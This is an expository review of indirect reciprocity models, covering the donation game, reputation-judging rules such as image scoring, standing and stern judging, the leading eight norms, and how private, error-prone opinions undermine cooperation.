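# Indirect reciprocity among artificial agents: judging actions and judging actors

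## The donation game, reputations and rules for judging

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which an agent who helps someone gets help later from someone else. It works through reputation. Third parties see or hear about what the agent did, form an opinion, and treat the agent accordingly. Biologists and economists took an interest in it because it offers an answer to the old question of why people make sacrifices to help strangers they will probably never meet again. Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2021), in *The complexity of human cooperation under indirect reciprocity*, trace the idea to the biologist Richard Alexander, who held that interested observers constantly assess the members of a society.

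Direct reciprocity is simpler, because the same two agents meet repeatedly and each repays the other. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, describes the indirect version as "You scratch my back, and someone will scratch yours", and admits that this sounds less reliable. The usual explanation for why a stranger would return the favour is that helping protects the stranger's own reputation. Direct reciprocity depends on what one agent remembers about a partner, whereas indirect reciprocity, according to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, builds on the collective memory of a group.

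In a second kind of indirect reciprocity, someone who has received help passes it on to a third party out of gratitude. Santos and colleagues call this upstream reciprocity, while Sigmund calls it downstream. It requires no reputations, only a memory of having been helped, and models of judging leave it out.

### The donation game

Nearly all the theory uses the donation game. Two agents drawn at random from a population become donor and recipient. The donor can cooperate, paying a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or defect, in which case neither agent's payoff changes. For example, *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) sets b = 3 and c = 1.

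Suppose two agents each take one turn as donor to the other. If both help, each ends with 3 − 1 = 2. If both refuse, each ends with 0. If only one helps, the helper ends with −1 and the other with 3. Whatever the other agent does, refusing saves 1, so an agent who cares only about this encounter refuses. In a population of such agents, each member of a pair ends with 0 instead of the 2 they would get if both helped.

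The models rely mainly on three strategies. Unconditional cooperators always help, unconditional defectors never help, and discriminators help only recipients they consider good. Two labels and two acts also allow a fourth strategy, the "paradoxical" discriminator, which helps only recipients it considers bad. Modellers include it mostly for completeness.

Discriminators give a reputation its value. Helping costs 1 now, and a good reputation brings in 3 later if the next donor knows about it and acts on it. In the simplest model that Sigmund describes, discriminators can hold out against defectors if the probability q of knowing another agent's reputation exceeds c/b, which is one third here. Direct reciprocity has the same condition, except that q is replaced by the probability of another round between the same two partners.

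### What goes into a verdict

A strategy tells an agent how to behave. A separate rule tells observers what to think of that behaviour, and it is this judging rule that the dispute over actions and persons concerns. It can be written as a function:

donor's new reputation = d(donor's act, recipient's reputation, donor's current reputation)

Each of the three inputs takes one of two values, and so does the output. The rule is therefore a lookup table with at most eight entries, which is small enough for a person or a program to use.

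Researchers sort judging rules by how many of the inputs they use. A first-order rule uses only the act. A second-order rule adds the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the donor's own reputation before the act. There are 4 possible rules at first order, 16 at second order and 256 at third. Each count includes the simpler rules and some trivial ones, such as calling everybody good. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, point out that only 10 of the 16 are distinct, because "good" and "bad" are just labels and swapping them throughout leaves behaviour unchanged.

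The terminology is inconsistent beyond third order. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) study games in which both players act at the same time, and their fourth input is the other player's act. In the 2021 review by Santos and colleagues, the fourth input is the recipient's earlier reputation. Each choice gives 65,536 possible rules, but the two sets of rules are different.

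Four rules come up again and again:

| Judging rule | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

The first two columns of verdicts are the same for all four rules. Nobody in this literature seriously disputes that helping good recipients is good and refusing them is bad. The rules differ only in their verdicts on acts toward bad recipients. Since there are two such acts and two possible verdicts on each, these four rules cover every combination.

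Image scoring is the oldest of the four in computer simulations, and the only first-order one. Simple standing descends from a proposal by the economist Robert Sugden. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, everybody in Sugden's scheme starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to help someone else in good standing. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named stern judging in *Stern-Judging* and liked its lack of ambiguity, since exactly one act is good in any situation. Shunning is the harshest, since a donor who meets a bad recipient is judged bad whatever they do.

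### Judging the act and judging the person

The function d distinguishes the two kinds of judging. A rule is action-based if neither its verdict on helping nor its verdict on refusing depends on who was involved, and person-based if at least one of them does. Image scoring is action-based, and the other three rules in the table are person-based.

The literature has no fixed usage here. Most modelling papers refer only to orders, or to first-order and second-order information. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, come close to the distinction when they observe that most forms of judging concern the recipient's moral status as well as the action. The rule also goes by several names. Peña and colleagues call it a "social norm" and call a norm paired with a strategy a "moral system", but *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025)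 uses "social norm" for the pair.

"Person-based" can also mean two different things, because every encounter involves both a donor and a recipient. Simple standing, stern judging and shunning are recipient-sensitive, meaning that the verdict depends on whom the donor helped or refused. Of these, simple standing and stern judging allow justified defection, the refusal of a recipient who has a bad reputation, but shunning does not.

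Under an actor-sensitive rule, the judgment depends instead on the donor's current label. Peña and colleagues describe a third-order rule named Standing (without the "simple") under which a good donor turns bad only by refusing a good recipient, while a bad donor turns good only by helping someone. Refusing a bad recipient therefore leaves a good donor good and a bad donor bad. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, propose another rule, which they call Staying. If the recipient is bad, the observer does not judge the donor, who keeps their current label. Both rules are also recipient-sensitive, so the two categories overlap.

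Besides a donor's reputation, an observer might consider the donor's motive, identity or kind, such as whether it is a human or a machine. Each of these would need an extra input in the three-input function. Kawakatsu and colleagues model one such case, judgment by group, in which an observer watches and judges one randomly chosen member of a group, then gives the resulting label to every member. An agent judged this way has little reason to help anyone, because its label will most likely come from another member's conduct.

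Experiments with human judges can vary these inputs one at a time. The experiment in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* crossed two acts with three possible reputations (good, bad, or no information) for the donor and the same three for the recipient, giving 18 short scenarios.

### One refusal under four rules

Three agents, A, B and C, all start with good reputations. B has the chance to help C and refuses. Under all four rules, B now has a bad reputation because C's was good. Next, A, a discriminator, meets B and refuses to help. What should observers think of A?

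Under image scoring, A is bad because every refusal counts as bad. Under simple standing and stern judging, A is good because B's bad reputation justifies the refusal. Under shunning, A is bad.

These labels have a price. Suppose that A's next encounter is as a recipient, that the donor is a discriminator who has heard the verdict, and that nobody makes mistakes. A good label then brings A 3 and a bad label brings nothing, while helping B would have cost A 1. A's total over the two encounters looks like this:

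| Judging rule | If A refuses B | If A helps B |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0 | 2 |
| Simple standing | 3 | 2 |
| Stern judging | 3 | −1 |
| Shunning | 0 | −1 |

Under image scoring, A does better by helping a known cheat. Refusing would damage A's own reputation, which Sigmund regards as one reason discriminators fail under that rule. Under simple standing, refusing is better for A, but only by 1, so an A that helps everyone loses little. Under stern judging, refusing is better by 4. Under shunning, A gets a bad reputation whether it helps or not, so it saves 1 by refusing.

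Suppose instead that C already had a bad reputation when B refused to help. Under simple standing and stern judging, B's refusal was justified and B stayed good, so A does wrong by refusing B. A has done the same thing to the same agent as before, but the verdict changes because of the reputation of C, whom A may never have met. Under image scoring and shunning, A is bad in both cases. Recipient-sensitive judging therefore requires more record-keeping, since an observer judging A needs B's reputation, which depended in turn on C's. Sigmund notes that many participants in experiments seem to make do with first-order judging, possibly because anything more is hard work.

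The donor's own past can matter too. If A had been bad before meeting the bad B, simple standing and stern judging would both have made A good for refusing to help. Sigmund finds it odd that a bad agent can clear its name by refusing to help another bad agent. Under the third-order Standing rule, A would have stayed bad until it helped somebody.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

The description so far assumes that everyone acts as intended and judges correctly, but models add two main kinds of error. In an execution error, a donor means to help but fails, perhaps for lack of time or resources. Most models exclude the reverse error, in which a donor helps by accident. In a judging error, the observer assigns the wrong label, good instead of bad or the reverse. Santos and colleagues (2016) also include perception errors, in which a donor or an observer mistakes the recipient's reputation.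 They set execution errors at 8% and judging and perception errors at 1% each, while Kawakatsu and colleagues use 2% for both execution and judging errors.

The effect of a judging error depends on who hears about it. Reputations are public if all agents share one opinion of each agent. Researchers usually model this with a single observer who watches the encounter and announces a verdict that everyone adopts. If that observer makes a mistake, all agents hold the same wrong opinion of the donor, and the donor knows what that opinion is.

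When reputations are private, each observer keeps their own list. A population of 50 agents then holds 2,500 opinions, including each agent's opinion of itself, compared with 50 in a public system. Under a recipient-sensitive rule, an observer judges the donor using the observer's own opinion of the recipient. A donor who refuses to help someone they believe is bad may therefore lose the good opinion of an observer who thinks well of that recipient. Such disagreements can lead to more disagreement and undo cooperation, especially under stern judging. Action-based judging avoids this problem because observers who saw the same refusal don't need to agree about anyone's character to judge it the same way. Kawakatsu and colleagues also study an intermediate arrangement in which members of a group agree with one another but not with outsiders.

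Agents may also lack information about each other, and Sigmund distinguishes two ways that models treat this. In the early models, a donor who knows nothing about a recipient gives them the benefit of the doubt. In later ones, an observer who missed an encounter keeps their old opinion of the donor, which may be out of date.

### How evolutionary models test a rule

To find out whether a judging rule supports cooperation, modellers mostly ask what would happen if agents tended to copy the strategies of whoever was doing well. The central idea is evolutionary stability, which a strategy has if no rare alternative can outperform it once nearly everyone follows it.

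A worked case makes this concrete. Take a large population of discriminators under stern judging, with public reputations, b = 3, c = 1, and both error rates at 2%. A discriminator who meets a good recipient comes out good in two ways: by helping and being judged correctly, or by failing to help and being judged wrongly. The probability is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608. One who meets a bad recipient refuses, and comes out good with probability 0.98. If g is the share of good agents once reputations have settled, then

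g = 0.9608 g + 0.98 (1 − g)

which gives g ≈ 0.962. Donors therefore help in about 94% of encounters, and an agent who acts once as donor and once as recipient earns about 1.88.

A single unconditional defector among the discriminators has a good reputation only about 6% of the time, mostly after refusing to help someone bad. It rarely gets help and earns about 0.17. A single unconditional cooperator loses its good reputation whenever it helps a bad recipient, and earns about 1.74. A paradoxical discriminator earns next to nothing. None earns more than the discriminators' 1.88, so discriminators are stable here. Image scoring does not pass this sort of test. Among the 256 third-order rules, the theoretical biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found just eight, the "leading eight", that combine stability with high cooperation.

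Stability means only that a population can resist rare newcomers. A population of only defectors is stable too, since a lone discriminator has nobody to reward it. A stable population also may not help much. Santos and colleagues found in 2016 that discriminators resist invasion under shunning as well, but most of them have bad reputations and so refuse to help one another. They therefore report separately the share of encounters in which the donor helps, averaged over time.

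Simulations can follow a population through all its states, not only the nearly uniform ones. In the version that Santos and colleagues use, agents play many donation games while observers update reputations, and each strategy's average payoff is recorded. Then an agent compares its payoff with that of another and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff))

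where the difference is the other agent's payoff minus its own, and β sets how strongly payoffs matter. At β = 0 the formula is a coin toss. At β = 1, a defector earning 0.17 who looks at a discriminator earning 1.88 copies it about 85% of the time, and the discriminator would copy the defector about 15% of the time. So bad strategies sometimes spread by luck, and in a small population luck counts for a good deal. Every so often an agent also tries a strategy at random (a mutation), which keeps alternatives coming in. Then the cycle repeats.

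For very large populations, modellers often drop the randomness and use replicator equations, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Kawakatsu and colleagues use these equations. They also make the common assumption, used in calculating g, that reputations settle before anyone reconsiders their strategy.

Most of these models let strategies evolve but keep the judging rule fixed. Sigmund stresses that showing that no other strategy can invade therefore leaves open whether another judging rule could. Pacheco and colleagues let judging rules compete as well, with strategies spreading within tribes and rules spreading between them, and stern judging prevailed. But all members of a tribe still shared one rule. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* notes that standard models assume a single rule for the whole population, although people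 in experiments differ in the rules they apply.

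## Mathematical results when everyone shares the same reputations

When reputations are public, each agent has only one label or score to track, so a modeller can often derive the effects of a judging rule mathematically. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, introduced image scoring in this setting, using a finer scale than good and bad. An agent's score starts at 0, rises by one each time it helps, falls by one each time it refuses, and stays between −5 and +5. Each agent also has a threshold k and helps only recipients whose score is at least k. An agent with k = −5 therefore helps everybody, and one with k = +6 helps nobody.

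In one simulation with b = 1 and c = 0.1, 125 random pairs from a population of 100 met in each generation, and agents then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. By generation 166, every agent had k = 0, the strictest threshold at which agents still help newcomers with no record.

This outcome did not last once the simulation included mutation. When each offspring had a one-in-a-thousand chance of adopting a random threshold, the population cycled. Discriminators displaced defectors, unconditional cooperators then spread among the discriminators by chance, and defectors returned and exploited the cooperators. When Nowak and Sigmund excluded unconditional cooperators, cooperation lasted much longer.

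A simplified version with two scores shows where the weakness comes from. Discriminators can resist defectors if they know enough about one another (the condition q > c/b given earlier) and if a generation lasts more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds on average. With b = 3, c = 1 and full knowledge, this threshold is two rounds. But once the defectors are gone, everyone helps everyone, so discriminators and unconditional cooperators earn the same payoff. The share of discriminators can then drift down until defectors can return. Nowak and Sigmund also noticed that a discriminator who refuses to help a low scorer lowers its own score.

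### The case against image scoring

That last point became the main objection. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, argued analytically that it would not be in an individual's interest to use the image-scoring strategies that had done best in simulations. They pointed out that those simulations followed a small group with no gene flow from other groups. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, added errors and concluded that image scoring could not support indirect reciprocity under those conditions.

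A little algebra shows why, at least with two labels. Under image scoring, an agent's chance of a good label depends only on how often it helps. Let h be the share of its turns as donor in which it helps, and z the share of discriminators in the population. Its payoff from one turn as donor and one as recipient is then

constant + h × (bλz − c)

where the constant is the same for everyone. The factor λ allows for mistakes, and equals (1 − execution error) × (1 − 2 × judging error). With both error rates at 2%, λ is about 0.94.

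The sign of the bracket depends on the share of discriminators in the population and not on the recipient, so image scoring gives a player as much incentive to help bad recipients as good ones. If discriminators make up more than c/(bλ) of the population, about 35% when b = 3 and c = 1, every act of help leaves the helper better off, and the best strategy is to help everybody. Below that threshold, no act of help does, and the best strategy is to help nobody. A discriminator helps some recipients and refuses others, so its payoff always falls between the payoffs of these two strategies.

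Agent A, who did better by helping a known cheat, was one instance of this. How much such encounters matter depends on how often discriminators meet bad recipients. If nobody makes mistakes they never do, which is why cooperators merely tied with discriminators in the simplified model of 1998. With mistakes, each bad agent provokes refusals, and every refusal creates another bad agent. At error rates of 2%, the share g of good agents among discriminators settles where

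g = 0.9608 g + 0.02 (1 − g)

which gives g ≈ 0.34. Making the errors rarer does not help much, because as long as the two error rates are equal, g stays close to one third however small they are. If the only mistakes are failures to help, g falls all the way to zero.

The same calculation works for the other three rules. In the table below, nearly everyone is a discriminator, b = 3, c = 1, both error rates are 2%, and payoffs are for one turn as donor and one as recipient.

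| Judging rule | Discriminators with a good label | Discriminator earns | Lone cooperator earns | Lone defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 34% | 0.66 | 1.84 | 0.06 |
| Simple standing | 96% | 1.88 | 1.85 | 0.17 |
| Stern judging | 96% | 1.88 | 1.74 | 0.17 |
| Shunning | 34% | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Under image scoring, a lone cooperator earns almost three times as much as the discriminators around it, so cooperators spread, which eventually lets defectors in. Under simple standing, a discriminator's only advantage over a cooperator is the cost it saves by refusing bad recipients. Since only 4% of recipients are bad, its average payoff is just 0.04 higher. Discriminators are therefore barely stable, and in a small population luck could easily outweigh their lead.

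Under stern judging, a donor that helps a bad recipient also loses its good reputation, so the lead is larger, at 0.14. Discriminators also persist under shunning, but so many of them have bad reputations that donors help in only a third of encounters. A rule must therefore make refusing a bad recipient more beneficial to the donor than helping one. It must also let a donor that refuses keep its good reputation, or cooperation among the discriminators themselves breaks down.

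Panchanathan and Boyd found that cooperation was evolutionarily stable under a standing strategy. They also noted that an observer who uses standing needs information about intent, to tell a punishment from ordinary stinginess, whereas one who uses image scoring needs to know only what others did. In models with two labels, the recipient's reputation substitutes for information about intent.

### Defences of judging by the act

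Under image scoring, a mixture of strategies can persist only when discriminators make up exactly 35% of the population, because the bracket is then zero and all strategies earn the same. If the rest are mostly cooperators, the mixture corrects itself. Extra discriminators make helping more profitable, which benefits cooperators most, so the share of discriminators falls back. If the rest are mostly defectors, a small drop in the share of discriminators leads to general defection. Cooperators and defectors do equally well at the balance point, so only chance determines which is more common, and a population can drift from the first case to the second.

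A better defence is to use more than two reputations. On the original scale, a donor with a score of 2 can refuse a low scorer, drop to 1, and still get help from every agent with k = 0. *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2013) cites a model by Tanabe and colleagues in which image scoring can be stable with three reputation values but not with two. The case against judging by the act alone is therefore strongest for the two-label models that dominate the theory, and it might not apply to a rating system with a longer scale.

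Staying is a compromise, since it amounts to image scoring for encounters with good recipients and no judgment for the rest. Its advantage shows when discriminators are rare. Under each of the four rules in the table, discriminators outperform defectors only if they already make up more than c/(bλ) of the population, the same 35% as before. Under Staying, the threshold is

(c × judging error) / ((b − c) × λ)

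which comes to about 1%.

The gap arises because almost every recipient in a population of defectors is bad. Under image scoring and shunning, discriminators lose their good reputations when they refuse to help these recipients. Under simple standing and stern judging, defectors gain good reputations by refusing to help one another. In both cases, reputations no longer distinguish discriminators from defectors. Under Staying, reputations change only when the recipient is good, and in those encounters discriminators help and defectors don't.

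Once discriminators are common, Staying offers them about as little protection as simple standing does. A lone cooperator earns 1.84 against their 1.88.

### The leading eight

These comparisons cover only a few rules that people had already proposed. In 2004 Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically. They let a donor's choice depend on its own label as well as the recipient's, which gives 16 possible action rules, and paired each of these with each of the 256 judging rules up to third order. For each of the 4,096 pairs, they considered a population in which everyone used both rules, and checked whether agents with a different action rule could do better under the same judging rule. In the donation game with public reputations, only eight pairs, known as the "leading eight", were both stable and highly cooperative.

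All eight norms label a donor good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing one, whatever the donor's own reputation. Under all of them, a good donor refuses to help a bad recipient and stays good. Three verdicts remain open, all on acts toward bad recipients, and each can be good or bad, which gives eight combinations. *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) lists the norms in full, and the table here shows only the entries that differ.

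| Pair | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | What a bad donor does with a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Standing) | good | good | bad | helps |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | bad | good | bad | helps |
| L3 (simple standing) | good | good | good | refuses |
| L4 | good | bad | good | refuses |
| L5 | bad | good | good | refuses |
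| L6 (stern judging) | bad | bad | good | refuses |
| L7 (Staying) | good | bad | bad | refuses |
| L8 (Judging) | bad | bad | bad | refuses |

The last column follows from the two before it. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by c, so a bad donor facing a bad recipient should help only if helping would give it a good reputation and refusing would not. This is true only under L1 and L2.

None of the eight rules is action-based, because all of them allow justified defection. Six are also actor-sensitive. The other two, simple standing and stern judging, do not use the donor's own reputation.

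The search considered only challengers who accepted the residents' way of judging. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta partly removed this limitation by letting every agent watch every act and judge it by its own rule. Comparing every pair with every other would have taken more than 15 million tests, so they first selected the pairs that could resist challengers with the same judging rule, then tested those against all the rest. All of them resisted these challengers too, and the leading eight had the highest payoffs. However, the model had no judging errors, so it hardly tested what happens when observers see the same act differently.

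They also studied cheats, agents who sometimes defect regardless of the recipient's reputation in the hope that nobody notices. An honest population resists them if b times the probability of discovery exceeds c. With b = 3 and c = 1, observers must notice more than a third of such defections. The required share rises as cheating becomes more common. If agents under simple standing or stern judging already cheat a fifth of the time, observers must catch about 42% of cases to keep cheating from growing.

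### Judging good exactly what one would do

Peña and colleagues asked which combinations of acting and judging would survive in social dilemmas other than the donation game. In their simultaneous games, each agent gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T.

The analysis covers three classes of game. In a prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S), an agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma, with R = 2, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 0 at the usual values. In a snowdrift game (T > R > S > P), the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, just as a driver stuck behind a snowdrift would rather dig alone than stay there. In a stag hunt (R > T > P > S), each agent does best by matching the other. In all three classes, 2R is larger than T + S, so two cooperators together get more than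 a cooperator and a defector.

Peña and colleagues combined their 65,536 judging rules, which can draw on both agents' reputations and acts, with the 16 action rules to get 1,048,576 "moral systems". About half of these are duplicates with the labels swapped. For each distinct system, they calculated how often agents cooperate when both error rates are 2%. They then drew 1,000 sets of payoffs at random from each class of game and counted how often the system's action rule beat all 15 alternatives.

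A cluster of 1,024 systems was clearly separate from the rest, with high cooperation and high stability. Each had a discriminating action rule, under which a good agent cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. An agent whose own label is bad can behave in one of four ways under such a rule. A plain discriminator acts as it would if it were good, a contrite one cooperates with everyone, a "petulant" one defects against everyone, and an "obfuscated" one cooperates only with bad partners.

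All 1,024 also had judging rules that were "consistent" with their action rules. This means that, for every combination of reputations, doing what the action rule prescribes earns a good label and doing the opposite earns a bad one, provided that the partner has acted as prescribed. With four combinations and two possible acts, this condition fixes eight of the sixteen verdicts. The other eight can each be good or bad, so each action rule has 2⁸ = 256 consistent judging rules, and the four discriminating action rules have 1,024 in total.

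Consistency matters because discriminators need labels to identify agents like themselves. Peña and colleagues prove that, when agents always act as they intend, a system is consistent if and only if its followers are labelled good more often than any agent who deviates from it. Under an inconsistent system, some deviants are labelled good at least as often as the followers and receive as much help.

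Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta had already measured something similar, which they called coherence. Their index weights each situation by how often it occurs, so a mismatch in a rare situation barely affects it. Peña and colleagues require a match in every situation, and of the leading eight, only L2 (Consistent Standing) and L6 (stern judging) pass. All eight prescribe that a good agent defect against a bad partner, so a consistent rule must treat cooperating there as bad. This excludes L1, L3, L4 and L7. When both agents are bad, either cooperating or defecting should be good, but not both. Under L5 both are good, and under L8 neither is.

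All eight rules are stable in every prisoner's dilemma, including the donation game, so the other six fail only in other games, where consistency matters. For example, in a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, when a good agent meets one of the few bad ones, the bad agent cooperates under all of the leading eight because its partner is good. The good agent is supposed to defect, which earns it 3, but it would earn 4 by cooperating. Under L1, L3, L4 and L7 it stays good either way, so an agent who always cooperates does better and can invade. In the donation game, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2, and only this small advantage keeps simple standing stable.

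### Making amends

The 256 consistent systems with the contrite action rule were the most stable at every judging error rate examined except the largest. Nowak and Sigmund had tried a precursor of contrition in their 1998 simulations, using strategies under which an agent with a low score tried to raise it by helping anyone it met. Donors in those runs helped in at least 70% of encounters.

A contrite discriminator behaves differently from a plain one only when it and its partner are both bad, which happens rarely and by mistake. Peña and colleagues compare the payoffs of the two strategies over two rounds, starting with such a meeting. Suppose first that everyone else is a plain discriminator and judges accordingly. A contrite newcomer cooperates with its bad partner, gets S, and stays bad because the rule required defection. In the next round it meets a good agent and cooperates, which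 makes it good again, but its partner defects against it, so it gets S again. A plain discriminator would have defected in the first round, got P and become good at once, then got R in the second. The contrite newcomer therefore does better whenever 2S > P + R.

This never happens in the donation game, but it does in some snowdrift games. For example, when T = 10, R = 8, S = 5 and P = 0, the newcomer gets 10, compared with 8.

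In the reverse case, everyone is contrite and a plain discriminator arrives. It defects against a bad partner who is cooperating, and gets T. The defection leaves it bad, so its next partner defects against it and it gets S. A contrite agent would have got R twice. Since 2R is larger than T + S in every game considered, the plain discriminator can never gain. With the payoffs above, it gets a total of 15, compared with 16 for a contrite agent.

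The other two discriminating action rules do well in snowdrift games and stag hunts but fail in prisoner's dilemmas where 2R < T + P. In the donation game, this condition holds when the benefit is less than twice the cost. Peña and colleagues compare the petulant version to honour cultures, in which people restore their standing by retaliating and lose it by ignoring an insult.

Their theorem starts from 114,688 "righteous" systems, in which almost everyone is good and almost everyone cooperates. Of these, 12,800 resist unconditional defectors in every game, and 4,608 of those also resist unconditional cooperators. Only 256 resist every alternative action rule, and these are exactly the consistent contrite systems. L2 is the simplest of them and the only one in the leading eight.

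This result suggests that observers should consider more information about the agent when they judge an act. An agent who cooperates with a bad partner is making amends if its own reputation is bad, but has failed to punish if its reputation is good. An observer can tell these cases apart only by knowing the agent's reputation, since the act and the partner are the same in both. Nakamura and Ohtsuki earlier surveyed all three classes of game using judging rules that ignore the agent's own reputation, and found no system that was both stable and cooperative in all three. In the donation game alone, however, stern judging and simple standing are stable without this information.

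The theorem holds when agents always cooperate when they intend to and the rate of judging errors approaches zero. The results at 2% were computed numerically. Both the theorem and the computations assume a very large population that mixes at random, two agents per game, two labels, and one observer whose verdict everybody adopts. Newcomers can differ in how they act but not in how they judge, so the theorem does not cover competition between judging rules.

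It also assumes that agents use one system in every game. Peña and colleagues note that a population able to recognise which game it was playing could be stable using L3 in prisoner's dilemmas, L1 in snowdrift games and L5 in stag hunts, although all three systems are inconsistent. Whether consistency is needed therefore depends on how easily a whole society can tell its games apart and switch systems together.

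### When judging rules compete

Murase and Hilbe let judging rules evolve along with behaviour. Each simulated agent has an action rule and a judging rule, and copies both from agents who earn more. The simulations covered all 4,096 pairs that Ohtsuki and Iwasa had considered, or 2,080 after removing duplicates with swapped labels. Determining which pairs could replace which in a population of 50 took about 550 million simulations on a supercomputer.

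Unlike the agents in the work above, Murase and Hilbe's agents all see every encounter but judge it privately, and sometimes wrongly, which puts stern judging at a severe disadvantage. Its failure here therefore does not contradict its success when reputations are public. Murase and Hilbe point to a model by Kessinger and colleagues in which gossip keeps opinions aligned within groups and evolution favours stern judging.

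With all 2,080 pairs in one well-mixed population, donors helped less than 20% of the time. When only rules that ignore the donor's own reputation were allowed, donors hardly ever helped. The problem was much the same as in 1998. L1, L2 and L7 could displace defectors, but unconditional cooperators then drifted in, directly or by way of other pairs, and defectors followed. Simple standing had a further problem. Other researchers had shown that it is stable under private judging once it is common, but it could not get started among defectors, because they refused one another and simple standing gave many of them good reputations for doing so.

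The main difference between L1 and simple standing is that under L1 a bad agent who refuses to help another bad agent stays bad, so defectors cannot restore each other's good reputations. L2, L7 and L8 share this feature, which also allows Staying to spread from a small minority when reputations are public.

Murase and Hilbe then divided the population into many groups. Agents played only within their own group and usually copied its members, but occasionally copied someone from another group. Almost full cooperation evolved over a wide range of benefits and error rates, with L1 and a close variant of it usually the most common pairs. A few groups of defectors always survived, which kept unconditional cooperators from taking over the other groups. This result required enough groups and observers who used the donor's reputation. Without the donor's reputation, cooperation mostly stayed below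 50%.

L1, the winning rule, is still close to image scoring. Under L1, helping is always good, and refusing is bad unless a good agent refuses a bad one. Observers who disagree about a recipient will therefore still agree about a donor who helps. They need to consider the reputations of the donor and recipient only when the donor refuses.

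## Simulations in which each agent keeps its own opinions

In Murase and Hilbe's simulations, the agents all watched the same encounters but still formed different opinions, and stern judging performed much worse as a result. A few mistaken judgments can do this much damage because, under a rule that considers the recipient's reputation, an observer's opinion of one agent affects its opinion of the next.

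### How one wrong verdict spreads

Suppose everybody uses stern judging and starts out good. B helps C. Observer X correctly records B as good, but observer Y mistakenly records B as bad. Nobody makes another mistake.

Now A meets B, thinks B is good, and helps. X also thinks B is good, so X judges A good for helping. Y thinks B is bad, so Y judges A bad. If A had shared Y's opinion of B and refused, X would have judged A bad and Y would have judged A good. Whatever A does, the two observers disagree about A. They will then disagree about the next agent who helps or refuses A, and so on.

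Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, attribute the collapse of stern judging to this lack of a way to repair a mismatch. They add that two observers, X and Y, who disagree about an agent B will go on disagreeing about it whatever it does and whoever it meets, which is slightly too strong. If B next acts toward someone X and Y agree about, they will reach the same verdict on B. But by then another agent has probably acted toward B, and X and Y disagree about that agent. On average one disagreement replaces another, so the total would drift up and down without any trend if new mistakes did not push it up.

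Under image scoring, Y's mistake affects only Y's opinion of B. When A helps B, both observers think A is good. If another agent shares Y's low opinion of B and refuses to help, both observers think the refusing agent is bad, which may be unfair, but they still agree.

### Two observers, round by round

Suppose two observers see every act correctly but each reverse 2% of their verdicts at random, and donors always do what they intend. Under image scoring, the observers agree about a donor if both judge correctly or both reverse their verdicts, which has a probability of 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608. Their agreement stays at about 96% because no verdict depends on an earlier one.

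Under stern judging, let q now stand for the share of agents about whom the two observers agree. If they agree about a recipient, they agree about the donor with probability 0.9608. If they disagree about the recipient, they should reach opposite verdicts on the donor, and they agree only if exactly one of them slips. The probability of that is 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0392. After a round in which every agent has acted once as donor, their agreement is

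q' = 0.9608q + 0.0392(1 − q)

Starting from full agreement, q falls to 96% after one round, 83% after five, 72% after ten and 60% after twenty. It tends to 50%, the agreement expected if two observers tossed coins. Greater accuracy only delays the decline. With 0.2% of verdicts reversed instead of 2%, agreement takes about a hundred rounds to fall to 72%.

Uchida and Sasaki reached the same end point analytically for a very large population in which only some agents see each encounter. They proved that under stern judging, half of all opinions end up good unless everyone sees everything and nobody misjudges. This result does not depend on the size of the error rate or the frequency of execution errors. They also simulated 100 agents, with 99% of them seeing each encounter and 1% of verdicts wrong. After 50 encounters the agents still agreed about almost everyone, but after 5,000 their opinions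 looked random. By then each agent had been donor about 50 times, and the equation above, with 1% of verdicts reversed, gives 57% agreement even before allowing for missed encounters.

*Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) derives the whole distribution of opinions, not just the average, under four rules for a large population of discriminators who see every act. Its formulas give the figures below when observers reverse 2% of verdicts and donors make no mistakes. Because donors help exactly those they consider good, the third column is also the share of encounters in which they help.

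| Judging rule | Two observers agree | Opinions that are good | When disagreement about the recipient spreads to the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 96.1% | 50% | never |
| Simple standing | 95.9% | 96% | only if the donor refuses |
| Stern judging | 50% | 50% | always |
| Shunning | 96.0% | 2% | only if the donor helps |

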